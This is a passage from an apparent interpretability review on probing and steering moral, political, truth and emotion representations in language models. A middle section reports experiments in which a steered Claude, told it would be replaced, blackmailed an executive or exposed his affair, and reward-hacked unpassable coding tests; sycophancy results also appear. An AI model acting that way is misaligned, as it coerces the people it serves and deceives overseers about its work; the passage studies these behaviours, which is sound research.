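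Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a probe for each of the six moral foundations, mainly in OLMo-2 1B, a small model. Each probe separated sentences about one foundation from neutral sentences of similar length, syntax and topic. The six probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, where 1 would mean a single moral direction and 0 would mean six unrelated ones. The same procedure gave an average of only 0.013 for six non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic.

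The choice of neutral sentences strongly affects how similar the concepts appear. When Reblitz-Richardson contrasted the non-moral concepts with one common set of neutral sentences, their average similarity rose to 0.53, because every direction then pointed away from the same place.

If the moral directions share one component and are otherwise unrelated, a cosine of 0.26 means that this component accounts for 26% of each direction's squared length, and the other 74% is specific to each moral foundation. A separabilist about thick concepts might hope for roughly this pattern, with a shared evaluation and separate descriptions. But the probes distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones, not good acts from bad ones, so the shared component may represent moral relevance. It could also represent emotional intensity, a possibility Reblitz-Richardson leaves open.

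Moral foundations theory also predicts that care, fairness and liberty will form one group, and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. Reblitz-Richardson did not find these groups. But the test was weak because there are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three, so even a perfect match would have had a p-value of 0.10. The test also grouped six directions rather than individual texts.

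In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) built vectors for five moral foundations in 14 models and measured where individual Reddit posts fell along each one. In the seven models without post-training, posts about a foundation differed from the comparison texts by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. If both distributions are normal with the same spread, they overlap by 94% at the smallest difference and 72% at the largest. The overlap is probably larger in ordinary text, because Yu and colleagues chose the layer with the greatest separation and kept only posts with one confident label.

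Yu and colleagues interpret the separate directions as support for several moral foundations over a single dimension of harm. However, building one vector for each of the five foundations will always produce five vectors, and those vectors can still share a component for harm. They also found that the SAE latents most aligned with care included some for physical suffering and others for emotional distress. As with the supposed subtypes of joy, these two may really differ without having a boundary between them.

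### Political leaning

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to find a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B. A trained probe had an AUC of 0.945, meaning that a random Republican tweet would score higher than a random Democratic one 94.5% of the time. Scoring tweets along the difference between the parties' average activations gave an AUC of only 0.715. Tam infers from this gap that partisanship has more than one dimension.

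A single partisan dimension could produce the same gap. Suppose an activation vector has two entries, where the first is a partisan signal plus a topic signal and the second is the topic signal alone. The parties' average partisan signals differ by 2, with a standard deviation of 1 within each party. The topic signal has a standard deviation of 2.3 and the same average in both parties. The difference of means then points along the first entry, which has an AUC of about 0.71. A probe that subtracts the second entry from the first removes the topic signal and has an AUC of 0.92.

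Tam also found that some of the model's answers kept a partisan slant after the direction was removed. This may indicate further dimensions, but Tam notes that later layers could instead have restored the signal. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) learns separate vectors for several political dimensions, but it assumes those dimensions at the outset, so it can't show how many the model has.

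Even party membership, which is categorical, does not clearly produce two clusters. The average Republican and Democratic tweets were 1.94 standard deviations apart on Tam's probe, just under the distance at which two equal groups form separate peaks. Many tweets, such as holiday greetings, carry no partisan signal.

Whether a model places liberal or conservative words closer to "good" depends on the perspective it adopts. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) measured the positions of 9,493 words on a liberal–conservative axis and a good–bad axis in Llama 3.1 8B. When they specified no perspective, the two sets of positions had almost no correlation (0.02). When they told the model to respond as a liberal Democrat, words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" (0.75). When they told it to respond as a conservative Republican, words closer to "conservative" were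 closer to "good" instead (0.79).

So a model can represent political leaning without attaching a fixed value to either side. The valence of a thick concept may likewise change with context. But the researchers rebuilt both axes for each persona, so the correlations don't show whether the axes moved, the words moved, or both. They also used activations from the end of the prompt, just before the model answers. When they averaged over the prompt's tokens instead, the differences between personas had nearly the same pattern but were about half as large.

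### Truth and honesty

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that a single direction could separate true statements from false ones. According to Vicidomini's *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), Bürger and colleagues showed in 2024 that truth occupies a subspace with more than one dimension, although part of the representation works for both affirmative and negated statements.

Negation illustrates why one direction may not be enough. Let t and p be perpendicular directions of equal length, where t points toward truth in every sentence, and p points toward truth in affirmative sentences but toward falsehood in sentences containing "not". True affirmative statements are at t + p and false ones at −t − p. True negated statements are at t − p and false ones at −t + p. A probe trained only on affirmative statements will learn t + p and give every negated statement a score of zero,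 so it can't separate true negated statements from false ones. A probe trained on both kinds can learn t.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested how far truth directions generalise in Llama 3.3 70B. They used statements that were true by definition, empirically, logically, within a work of fiction, or ethically, meaning that they described conduct people generally accept as right. Probes trained on any one of the five types worked well on the others. That this transfer included ethics is notable, because whether an act is right is a different question from whether a statement is accurate. A shared good–bad axis might account for some of the transfer.

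The same probes almost completely failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which the model changes its answer to match what a user believes. Their AUC was about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. But a probe trained on all the domains did well on each, and Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specialised truth directions coexist.

The joint probe's success is weak evidence for a general truth direction, because a probe that added together a separate, perpendicular direction for each domain would also work on every domain. The transfer among the five types is better evidence, because each of those probes was trained on only one type. Sycophantic lying seems to be at least partly separate, and post-training increases the separation. Probes trained on the non-ethical types had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 0.62 in the chat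 version.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that the truth directions for different tasks are nearly perpendicular. However, cosine similarity can exaggerate such differences. Suppose two probes share a component of length 1, and each has its own random component of length 3 in directions along which the activations hardly vary. Their cosine similarity is only 0.1, but they give almost the same score to every text. Ying and colleagues found that a similarity measure weighted by the variation in the activations explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

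That correction can't explain every failure, because some probes also perform poorly on new tasks. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that truth probes could fall to chance accuracy when a statement required the model to count more than two items in a list, even in a familiar factual domain. Truth directions also changed with the layer and the instructions in the prompt. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) reports that several perpendicular directions can each change a model's judgments of truth, which is another reason a single direction seems insufficient.

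Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, question whether true and false are opposite ends of one axis. In 16 models, they trained separate probes for true statements, false statements and statements that are neither, such as claims about invented cities. They conclude that models encode truth and falsehood asymmetrically and have a third signal for "neither".

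But probes of this kind can look asymmetrical even when true and false are exact opposites. For example, if true statements are at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and the rest at (0, 1), the direction from the average of the other two groups to the true group is (1.5, −0.5), and for the false group it is (−1.5, −0.5). The cosine similarity of these two directions is −0.8 instead of −1. The third signal may also reflect unfamiliarity, because the statements that were neither true nor false used made-up names.

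### Harmfulness and character traits

*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) describes 55 probe directions for different kinds of harm. They form a subspace with relatively few dimensions, and one direction captures much of its structure. That direction may be a general harmfulness axis. But Reblitz-Richardson's experiment with neutral sentences shows that a common comparison set can give even unrelated concepts a shared direction. A harmfulness axis would be more convincing if it still appeared when each harmful text was compared with its own closely matched harmless text.

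Character traits seem to have more than one major axis. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, or directions for individual traits. Later researchers studied how large collections of such vectors are arranged. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had models play many characters and found that the leading component of the resulting vectors separated roles such as ghost and bard from roles such as evaluator and consultant. They interpret this component as similarity to the model's default assistant character. When they used 240 traits instead of roles, the leading component ran from "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter" to "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm".

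The assistant axis may predate assistant training. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that adding the assistant direction to base models made them favour helpful human characters and agreeable traits, which suggests that assistant training built on an arrangement the models had already learned from text.

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) reports a different pair of leading axes among 385 traits. The first explains 37% of the variance and runs from vague or superficial to precise and knowledgeable. The second explains 22% and runs from hostile or withdrawn to warm. No other component reached 10%. The two axes resemble the intellectual and social axes that psychologists found in 1968 in human judgments of trait words.

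The two accounts may be compatible. A "methodical" and "calm" character scores well on both the intellectual and social axes, and a "flippant" and "bitter" one scores badly on both, so the assistant axis could run diagonally between those two axes. As with the competing axes for human affect, the angles between traits can't show which description is right.

### Where a boundary could come from

Each of these concepts has some evidence for a shared axis, but the evidence for further, separable parts varies.

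| Concept | Main finding | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| General evaluation | Three components explain 33–45% of the variance among axes in Llama | A good–bad axis plus other content |
| Moral foundations | Six directions with an average similarity of 0.26 | A shared part and several separable parts |
| Political leaning | One strong partisan direction | An axis; the number of further dimensions is unclear |
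| Truth and honesty | Good transfer among some types, poor transfer to sycophantic lying | A partly shared axis and several separable parts |
| Harmfulness | 55 directions with one dominant component | A shared axis, if it survives matched controls |
| Character traits | Two components explain 59% of the variance among traits | At least two axes |

None of these findings establishes whether individual cases form clusters. Cruelty comes in degrees, and a model may represent truth in degrees too, even though a statement about a city's location is either true or false. The model has only the evidence in its training text, which may support a statement strongly, weakly or not at all, so its truth axis could measure confidence. Most experiments can't show whether a model represents truth as clusters or a continuum, because they use only clearly true and clearly false statements.

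*Persona Perspectives* trained truth probes on uncontroversial statements and then applied them to contested political claims that liberals tend to endorse. When the model had no persona, one probe gave these claims a median probability of 86% of being true, and another gave them 68%. These intermediate values suggest a gradient between true and false, but, as with the misclassified emotional comments, a position near the boundary can have other causes.

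A better test, like the one with Tylenol doses, would vary a number within one sentence. For example, the claim that Lyon has more than N residents becomes false once N reaches the city's population. If a model's reading along a truth direction jumps near that value, the model may have a boundary that matches the one in the world. If the reading falls gradually over a wide range, the direction probably measures confidence. A similar test for cruelty could vary how long an owner leaves a dog outside in the cold. The act gets worse with time, but there is no exact minute when it becomes cruel, so a sudden jump would be a boundary that exists only in the model.

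## Do categories or dimensions better predict what a model does?

A jump in a model's activation along a cruelty direction affects behaviour only if later layers respond to it, which steering experiments test directly. If valence and arousal drive the effects of steering, emotions close together on the circumplex should change behaviour in similar ways. Desperation and nervousness are both unpleasant and activated, but they could still have different effects if the specific emotion matters.

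### Preferences among activities

Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between 64 activities, two at a time. They presented every pair in both orders, which made 4,032 comparisons. They used the choices to calculate an Elo rating for each activity, like the ratings of chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583.

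They then measured how strongly each emotion vector was active while Claude read about each activity. The "blissful" vector's activation correlated with Elo at 0.71, and the "hostile" vector's at −0.74. To test whether the vectors influence preferences, they added one vector at a time to the model's activations for half of the activities and left the other half unsteered. "Blissful" raised the steered activities' Elo ratings by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that Claude picks half the time against some rival would be picked 77% of the time after "blissful" steering and 15% of the time after "hostile" steering. Across 35 vectors, an emotion's correlation with preference predicted its steering effect (r = 0.85).

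Both accounts predict this result. If only valence affected preferences, the vector for a pleasant emotion would be more active on preferred activities, and adding it would make an activity more attractive, in proportion to how pleasant the emotion is. The 35 vectors would therefore fall close to a line. A more informative test would be to predict the 35 effects from human ratings of valence and arousal and see how much variation is left over.

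Preferences may not follow valence in every analysis. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) discusses the system card, or safety report, for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. There, emotion readings on preferred tasks correlated with arousal at 0.35 to 0.43 across models, but with valence at only −0.14 to 0.22.

### Blackmail and reward hacking

Sofroniew and colleagues also steered Claude in a scenario where it works as a company's email assistant. It learns that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognised such scenarios as tests. They measured steering strength as a fraction of the typical length of an activation vector.

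| Steering at strength 0.05 | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Add "desperate" | 72% |
| Subtract "desperate" | 0% |
| Add "calm" | 0% |
| Subtract "calm" | 66% |

Results were similar for reward hacking, in which a model passes a task's tests without doing what the task intends. The researchers used seven coding tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. As they raised the strength of "desperate" from −0.1 to 0.1, the rate of hacking rose from about 5% to 70%. Raising "calm" over the same range lowered the rate from about 65% to 10%.

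Desperation is unpleasant and activated, and calmness is the reverse, so a two-dimensional account predicts these opposite effects. Other emotions seem to fit this account less well. Adding either "happy" or "sad" lowered the rate of blackmail, so Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that valence alone is not enough to drive it.

But valence and arousal together can account for both. Suppose an emotion's effect on blackmail is its arousal minus 0.3 times its valence. The table below applies this rule to the angles Russell calculated for emotion words in 1980, using his "tense" in place of "nervous".

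| Emotion | Pleasantness | Arousal | Predicted effect | Result in Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.72 | −0.69 | −0.91 | Adding it lowers blackmail |
| Happy | 0.99 | 0.14 | −0.16 | Adding it lowers blackmail |
| Sad | −0.89 | −0.46 | −0.20 | Adding it lowers blackmail |
| Nervous | −0.05 | 1.00 | 1.01 | Subtracting it raises blackmail |

The rule gets the first three right, but this is weak evidence because I can choose the weights after seeing the results. It fails on nervousness. Under the rule, adding a highly activated emotion should increase blackmail and subtracting it should reduce blackmail, but subtracting "nervous" increased it. In those runs, Claude's reasoning was confident and showed few moral reservations. Nervousness may restrain the model in a way that desperation does not, which is hard to explain by their positions on the circumplex.

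Anger doesn't fit a simple rule either. Blackmail peaked when the researchers added "angry" at a strength of about 0.025 and declined at higher strengths. At 0.1, Claude told the whole company about the affair, which left it nothing to threaten the executive with. Strongly subtracting "calm" often had the same result. Blackmail therefore declined because Claude switched to another harmful act, not because it behaved better. Categories and dimensions could each explain this pattern, since a dimension can have its largest effect at a moderate level.

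The tone of Claude's writing is another reason to doubt that valence and arousal are enough to predict what it does. On one coding task, adding "desperate" at 0.05 and subtracting "calm" at 0.05 each raised the rate of hacking from 30% to 100%. Claude's text showed no clear signs of emotion when "desperate" was added, but when "calm" was subtracted, it wrote in capitals and openly wondered whether it was supposed to cheat. If the two changes were the same movement in valence and arousal, they should have changed the writing in the same way too. However, one movement may have been larger than the other, since visible agitation generally increased with steering strength.

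### Emotions or situations?

Peiris points out that unpleasant emotions have opposite effects in two parts of the Mythos Preview system card. In one set of experiments, positive emotion vectors increased destructive actions and negative ones reduced them, apparently by making the model deliberate before acting. In another, activity of the "desperate" vector rose before the model hacked a task and fell once the model had found a workaround.

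This could be because specific emotions have different effects, with paranoia encouraging caution and desperation encouraging shortcuts. Peiris instead thinks the vectors partly represent situations. Human writers use the language of desperation when someone is running out of options, so a vector built from desperate stories may represent the lack of options rather than the feeling. As support, Peiris notes that a vector for perfectionism, a personality trait, had much the same effect as one for paranoia.

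This is plausible, and the steering results can't rule it out. Peiris's argument from tone is weaker. The argument is that if desperation caused the hacking, adding more of it should have made the writing visibly desperate. But a representation can affect a decision without changing the text's style, just as a person can write a composed email while acting out of desperation.

A model's behaviour also depends on the task. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that emotion steering in economic games shifted decisions partly as research on people would predict, but that the effects depended heavily on the model and the game. The smallest Qwen2.5 model shifted in a human-like direction when responding to offers in the ultimatum game, but hardly at all in a game about escalating a conflict. Predicting behaviour from an emotion's name or its coordinates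 would therefore also require some description of the situation.

### Steering along valence and arousal

Sun and colleagues steered with the axes themselves, which they had fitted to models' own ratings of emotion words. They steered Llama 3.1-8B in 12 directions around the plane as it answered 130 prompts without emotional language, such as a request to describe someone opening a letter. Two automatic scoring systems rated the tone of the replies.

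| Direction | Change in rated valence | Change in rated arousal |
|---|---|---|
| More pleasant | +0.75 | +0.49 |
| Less pleasant | −0.73 | +0.22 |
| More activated | Negligible | +0.50 |
| Less activated | Negligible | −0.16 |

These are changes at the greatest strength on a scale from 1 to 5. The valence axis clearly controls how pleasant the text is. The arousal axis is less distinctive, since steering towards pleasantness raised rated arousal almost as much as steering towards arousal did. Sun and colleagues attribute this to a general property of language, that people rate strongly pleasant and unpleasant words as higher in arousal than neutral ones.

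They then measured sycophancy on three sets of multiple-choice questions, as the share of answers that matched an opinion the user had stated. On political questions, the share was 78% without steering, 61% with arousal reduced at strength 0.30 and 84% with it increased. Steering arousal changed the share on philosophical questions by only a few points. Steering valence had less consistent effects. Reducing valence lowered the share to 47% on political questions, but on questions about language research, both reducing and increasing valence lowered the share.

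If each political question had two possible answers, a model answering at random would match the user about half the time. The fall to 47% could then mean that strong steering disrupted the model's answers rather than making it more independent. Disruption probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because sycophancy had already dropped to 62% at a strength of 0.20, where the same model produced very little abnormal text in other tests.

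Sun and colleagues also steered along random directions, some in the valence–arousal plane, some perpendicular to it and some unrestricted. None had much effect. This is puzzling for the directions in the plane, because they all mix valence and arousal, and at least some should have changed behaviour if steering along those two axes does.

The random directions outside the plane rule out the possibility that any push of that size would have worked. But they barely test the part of an emotion vector that lies outside the plane. In a space with as many dimensions as Llama's, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016, so a random direction would miss almost all of whatever distinguishes fear from anger.

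Sycophancy also seems to work differently in Claude and Llama. In Claude, adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" increased sycophancy, and subtracting them made replies harsher. Calmness is low in arousal, so Claude's sycophancy seems to follow valence, whereas Llama's followed arousal more consistently. This may be because the tests differed. Claude had to respond in its own words to claims, such as that someone's paintings predicted disasters, while Llama only had to pick an answer.

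### A word-level explanation

Sun and colleagues propose that steering along the axes changes behaviour by changing which words the model is likely to use. Words that often begin a helpful reply, such as "Here", lie in a somewhat more pleasant and activated region of the plane than words that often begin a refusal. Steering towards arousal therefore makes compliant openings more likely, and the model then continues the reply to fit its opening. This explanation doesn't require the model to represent anyone's emotional state.

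To test this, the researchers froze the scores of 21 such words at the values the model had given them at the start of its reply. Refusals became much rarer, while freezing 21 random words had no effect, so the words clearly matter to the behaviour. Freezing them also widened the gap between the refusal rates with and without steering, although the researchers conclude that the effect of steering collapsed. One reason for the wider gap may be that steering had already altered the scores before they were frozen. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of steering's effect depends on these words.

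The explanation also works better for refusals than for sycophancy. When the answer to a multiple-choice question is a letter, neither "A" nor "B" is more pleasant.

### Single emotions against the axes

An appendix by Sun and colleagues compares the axes with vectors for six emotions. Llama rated anger and disgust similarly, at −0.67 and −0.80 for valence and 0.87 and 0.73 for arousal. Subtracting their vectors should therefore have had similar effects.

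| Vector subtracted | Sycophancy at strength 0.20 | Sycophancy at strength 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| Anger | 79.0% | 74.4% |
| Disgust | 71.8% | 67.2% |
| Excitement | 77.8% | 72.4% |

The effects of subtracting anger and disgust on sycophancy differ by about 7 points at both strengths, and anger's effect is closer to that of excitement, an emotion of opposite valence. Arousal can't easily explain the gap. Lowering arousal reduced sycophancy, so subtracting anger, the more activated emotion, should have reduced it more than subtracting disgust did. The researchers list a 21-point drop for fear at the higher strength, but their text calls disgust's 11-point drop the largest, so one of the two is probably a mistake.

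Sun and colleagues argue that the valence and arousal axes are more useful than single emotions because their effects are more consistent across behaviours. They also describe each emotion vector as a mixture of the two axes. Their refusal results don't fit that description. Adding any of the six emotion vectors made Llama refuse more often, but adding arousal made it refuse less often. Excitement has the highest arousal rating of all 27 emotions, so on that description it should have reduced refusals too.

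The baseline probably explains this. Each vector is the average for one emotion minus the average for neutral comments, so all six contain whatever distinguishes emotional comments from neutral ones. The researchers removed most of that shared part by subtracting the average of the emotion vectors before they looked for the axes. Steering with "excitement" therefore adds something that neither axis contains, but it may be emotionality in general rather than a category.

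Human judgments suggest that shared and specific parts both affect the text. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), people rated six emotions in steered text, and steering succeeded for five of them. They rated text steered towards anger as angrier, but also as more disgusted, sadder and slightly more fearful. Steering towards disgust also raised anger ratings. A shared component of unpleasantness would produce this pattern, but so might ordinary angry text, since people often see disgust in anger.

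### Moving along a curve

Researchers have also steered models between values of one concept. Bhalla and colleagues averaged Llama's activation vectors for each of several values, such as Wednesday and Thursday, and moved the model's activations gradually from one average to the next. The probabilities of the corresponding words changed smoothly. The same happened when the model named colours from the numerical codes used on web pages.

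*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares two routes between such averages, a straight line and a curve fitted through the activations. The model answered questions such as what day comes four days after Monday, while the researchers steered it through 50 points on each route. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle an unrelated word was sometimes more likely than any day.

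A circle of radius 1 with the seven days of the week evenly spaced around it shows why. Tuesday and Friday are 154° apart, and the straight line between them passes within 0.22 of the centre, where all seven days are at similar distances. Wednesday or Thursday is the nearest day along only 29% of the line, compared with 67% of the arc between them. The straight line also passes through activations that ordinary text would not produce.

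This is good evidence that the curve matters to the model's output, but the order of the days adds little to it. A curve fitted through the averages for Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday will pass near them in that order, and the model will tend to name the nearest day. The same would be true of a curve through three unrelated concepts. The points between the averages are more informative. If the model splits its probability between neighbouring days there, and gives little to other words, then positions between the days are meaningful too.

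Emotions could behave the same way. Choi and Weber found that emotions form a V with neutral at its point. They suggest that steering from one arm to the other through neutral might produce more coherent text than steering directly between them. Another test would be to steer from the average for "annoyed" through the average for "angry" to the average for "furious". Smooth changes in behaviour along the way would favour a continuum, while a sudden change that recurred across prompts would suggest a boundary.

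### What removing a latent does

An SAE latent's label doesn't reliably predict how the latent affects the output. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same latent in many contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next words changed. If a latent worked like a steering direction, removing it would shift the scores in the same direction every time.

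The researchers studied three SAE designs for Gemma 2 2B. The main set of latents helped represent which country a city is in. Of the 10,632 that were active in enough contexts, only 25 had effects in one consistent direction. Depending on the design, 14% to 36% had effects that varied along a few directions. More than half fitted none of the patterns they tested for. Latents that helped the model copy words or follow rules given in the prompt were even less consistent, which makes sense because the right output changed with each prompt.

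The latents may still represent real categories. France is a distinct country, but removing a "France" latent might make "Japan" more likely in one sentence and "Spanish" in another. A latent for fear could likewise represent one thing and have different effects after "she ran because she was" and "the film was full of". Tiling could also contribute to these differences, since Bhalla and colleagues argue that changing one latent pushes an activation vector off a curve instead of along it. Hoang and colleagues did not study emotions, so the size of the problem for fear or disgust is unknown.

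### Removing valence and arousal from an emotion vector

The steering results leave open whether an emotion vector works through its valence and arousal or through the rest of its content. A direct test would separate the two. Let v be an emotion vector, and let p and a be perpendicular directions of length one for pleasantness and arousal. The part of v in the plane is

v_plane = (v·p)p + (v·a)a

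and the remainder is

v_rest = v − v_plane.

Researchers would steer with v, v_plane and v_rest separately. If the effect comes from valence and arousal, v_plane should change the model's behavior about as much as v does, and v_rest should have no effect. If the specific emotion matters, v_rest should still change behavior. For "desperate", v_rest would then increase blackmail and reward hacking without making the text less pleasant or more activated.

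Nobody seems to have published this test for emotion vectors. The closest result is from Sun and colleagues, who examined a direction that other researchers had built to control refusal. It lies at 86.5° to the valence–arousal plane, so less than 1% of its squared length is in the plane, yet it controls refusal more strongly than the valence or arousal axis does. A model's behaviour can therefore depend heavily on directions that lie mostly outside the plane. However, this direction was designed for one specific behaviour, unlike an emotion vector.

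The choice of axes could easily decide the outcome. Suppose "desperate" worked only through arousal, and the researchers' arousal axis had a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the one the model uses. Removing the researchers' axis would leave 1 − 0.9², or 19%, of the effect. Rescaling the remainder to the original length would raise this to 44%, which the researchers might mistake for evidence of a category.

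For arousal, 0.9 may be too high. When Sun and colleagues replaced the model's ratings of emotion words with people's ratings, the old and new valence axes had a similarity above 0.9, but the similarity of the arousal axes was only known to exceed 0.65. At 0.65, 58% of the effect would survive the removal. Hollowell also found that in Gemma, arousal no longer lined up with the second component when the components were computed from only the 45 emotions that people had rated. The test should therefore remove several versions of each axis together, and the researchers should check that steering with the remainder doesn't change the rated valence and arousal of neutral text.

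The two leading components miss most of the variance among Claude's emotion vectors, so the remainder of a vector would usually be longer than the part those components capture. Researchers should therefore compare the two parts both at their natural lengths and at equal lengths. They should also test a range of strengths, since an effect like anger's can rise and then fall as strength increases, and check that the generated text remains coherent.

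Even if the remainder affects behavior, it could be a third dimension, such as dominance. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) examined dominance across 27 emotions. Dominance correlated with valence at 0.96, but with valence removed, anger (0.06) and annoyance (0.10) scored higher on dominance than fear (−0.04) and nervousness (−0.08). Researchers should therefore repeat the test with dominance removed too. Dominance may not explain every difference in behavior, though, because disgust (0.04) scored almost the same as anger, and the two had different effects on sycophancy in Llama.

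Researchers can't remove dimensions indefinitely, because 170 of them would describe 171 emotion vectors completely. A fairer comparison is to fit a rule with two, three or four dimensions to the effects of some emotions and use it to predict the effects of others. Researchers could make a first attempt with the 35 vectors in the preference experiment, without any new steering.

Swapping parts between emotion vectors would be more decisive. Researchers could combine the valence and arousal of "nervous" with the remainder of "desperate", and vice versa. If blackmail rose whenever the remainder came from "desperate", the content specific to that emotion would be responsible. Peiris suggests that the emotion also needs to be separated from the situation. To do this, researchers could build another vector from stories in which a character runs out of options but stays calm, and see whether it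 had the same effect.

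## Can a method find either structure without assuming it?

Averaging a model's representations of texts by emotion name produces one vector per name, and fitting a curve through those averages produces a curve, whatever the underlying structure. Several newer methods search for groups or shapes with fewer decisions in advance. They still rely on assumptions, and most would produce much the same output for a continuum as for a set of clusters.

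### Grouping latents by when they are active

Bhalla and colleagues, who found that SAEs spread a continuous concept over many latents, also proposed a way to find the latents that represent the same concept. It uses the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. The procedure has four steps.

1. Record only whether each latent is on (+1) or off (−1) for each input, and ignore its strength.
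2. Fit a model in which the probability of a pattern s is proportional to exp(Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ). The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is on. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how latents i and j depend on each other once the model has accounted for all the others.
3. Put latents with strong couplings, positive or negative, into the same group.
4. Keep the groups whose codes vary mainly along a few dimensions.

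With only two latents, the coupling is a quarter of the natural logarithm of (both on × both off) / (only the first on × only the second on), where each term is a share of the inputs. Suppose each latent is on for 10% of inputs. If they are unrelated, both are on for 1% of inputs and the coupling is 0. If both are on for 5%, the coupling is 0.71, and if both are on for only 0.1%, it is −0.63.

Positive couplings suggest that latents jointly describe one shape, as in capture. Negative couplings suggest tiling, where each latent covers its own part of the shape. Dilution produces a mixture of positive and negative couplings. The grouping step ignores the sign because both kinds of coupling can link latents that describe the same concept.

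The procedure recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias when applied to an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B. It also found a group the researchers had not been looking for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a measurement is in scientific text. But they call this kind of recovery unreliable, because many latents have mixed roles. For example, a latent that helps represent both years and prices could join two unrelated groups. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) report trying a similar analysis on their own SAEs "without great success".

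The couplings also give little evidence about gaps. A "cold" latent and a "hot" latent might have a negative coupling because they cover opposite ends of a continuous scale, or because the model has two separate categories. The check for a few dimensions doesn't help either, since the centres of any three clusters lie in a plane.

The pattern of positive and negative couplings might be more informative. If overlapping latents cover a continuum, neighbours should have positive couplings and distant latents negative ones, whereas latents for mutually exclusive categories should all have negative couplings. This difference would be harder to detect if the model sometimes confuses the categories.

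### Blocks instead of single directions

Goodfire does not consider regrouping an SAE's latents the most efficient approach. Its researchers, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, instead trained block-sparse featurizers, which replace the single direction with a small subspace, or block. The underlying problem is to

minimise  ½‖x − (z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + …)‖² + λ × (number of active blocks).

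Each D is a block of b directions, and each z is a list of b coordinates that can be positive or negative. The penalty depends on how many blocks are active but not on the position within a block. A single block can therefore hold the whole valence axis, which an ordinary SAE splits in two. Solving this problem exactly is impractical, so Fel and colleagues trained three approximations. Two keep a fixed number of blocks, those with the longest z, and the third shrinks every block and drops the shortest.

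On artificial mixtures of lines and curved shapes, the best-matching block explained 93–97% of a shape's variance on average, compared with about 53% for the best latent in a TopK SAE. The researchers also measured the number of bits needed to describe an activation vector. Blocks save bits because one label identifies several directions. Specifying which 10 of 1,000 blocks are active takes about 78 bits, while specifying which 30 of 3,000 latents are active takes about 239. In DINOv3, a vision model, descriptions were shortest with blocks of two to four dimensions. Even blocks allowed up to 16 dimensions used only about three on average.

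Jerpelea and Ananthram obtained weaker results on their own artificial data. Blocks explained 77% of the variance on average, against 36% for SAE latents and 60–65% for latents grouped after training. When some concepts often occurred together, the grouped latents fell to 41–59%, while the blocks stayed at 77%. The method still split some shapes between two blocks, even when there were exactly as many blocks as shapes. It also put up to three straight features in one block. A three-dimensional block in a language model might therefore hold a space of emotions or three unrelated features.

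Blocks seem to assume little about whether a concept forms clusters or a continuum. Four clusters for fear, anger, sadness and disgust could sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, and a three-dimensional block could reconstruct them as well as it could a smooth surface. Researchers could then look for gaps inside the block.

However, the rule for selecting blocks can create a gap. If valence runs from −1 to 1 along a block, nearly neutral texts have codes with small magnitudes, so the rule may select other blocks for them. With a cutoff at 0.3, no text would appear between −0.3 and 0.3, and a continuous range would look like two clusters. Projecting every text onto the block's directions, whether or not the block is active, would avoid the gap but let in interference from other concepts.

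### Latents that describe curves

Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, changed the formula for a latent. Each latent in a bilinear autoencoder is a product of two projections, (l·x)(r·x). Sums of such products are quadratic, so their contours can be circles, ellipses and other curves. The autoencoder learns to rebuild the products of all pairs of entries in x instead of x itself:

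minimise  ‖xxᵀ − rebuilt xxᵀ‖² + α × density.

The density term is low when each latent responds strongly to a few inputs and weakly to the rest. It doesn't depend on the overall size of the responses, so the autoencoder can't lower it just by shrinking them.

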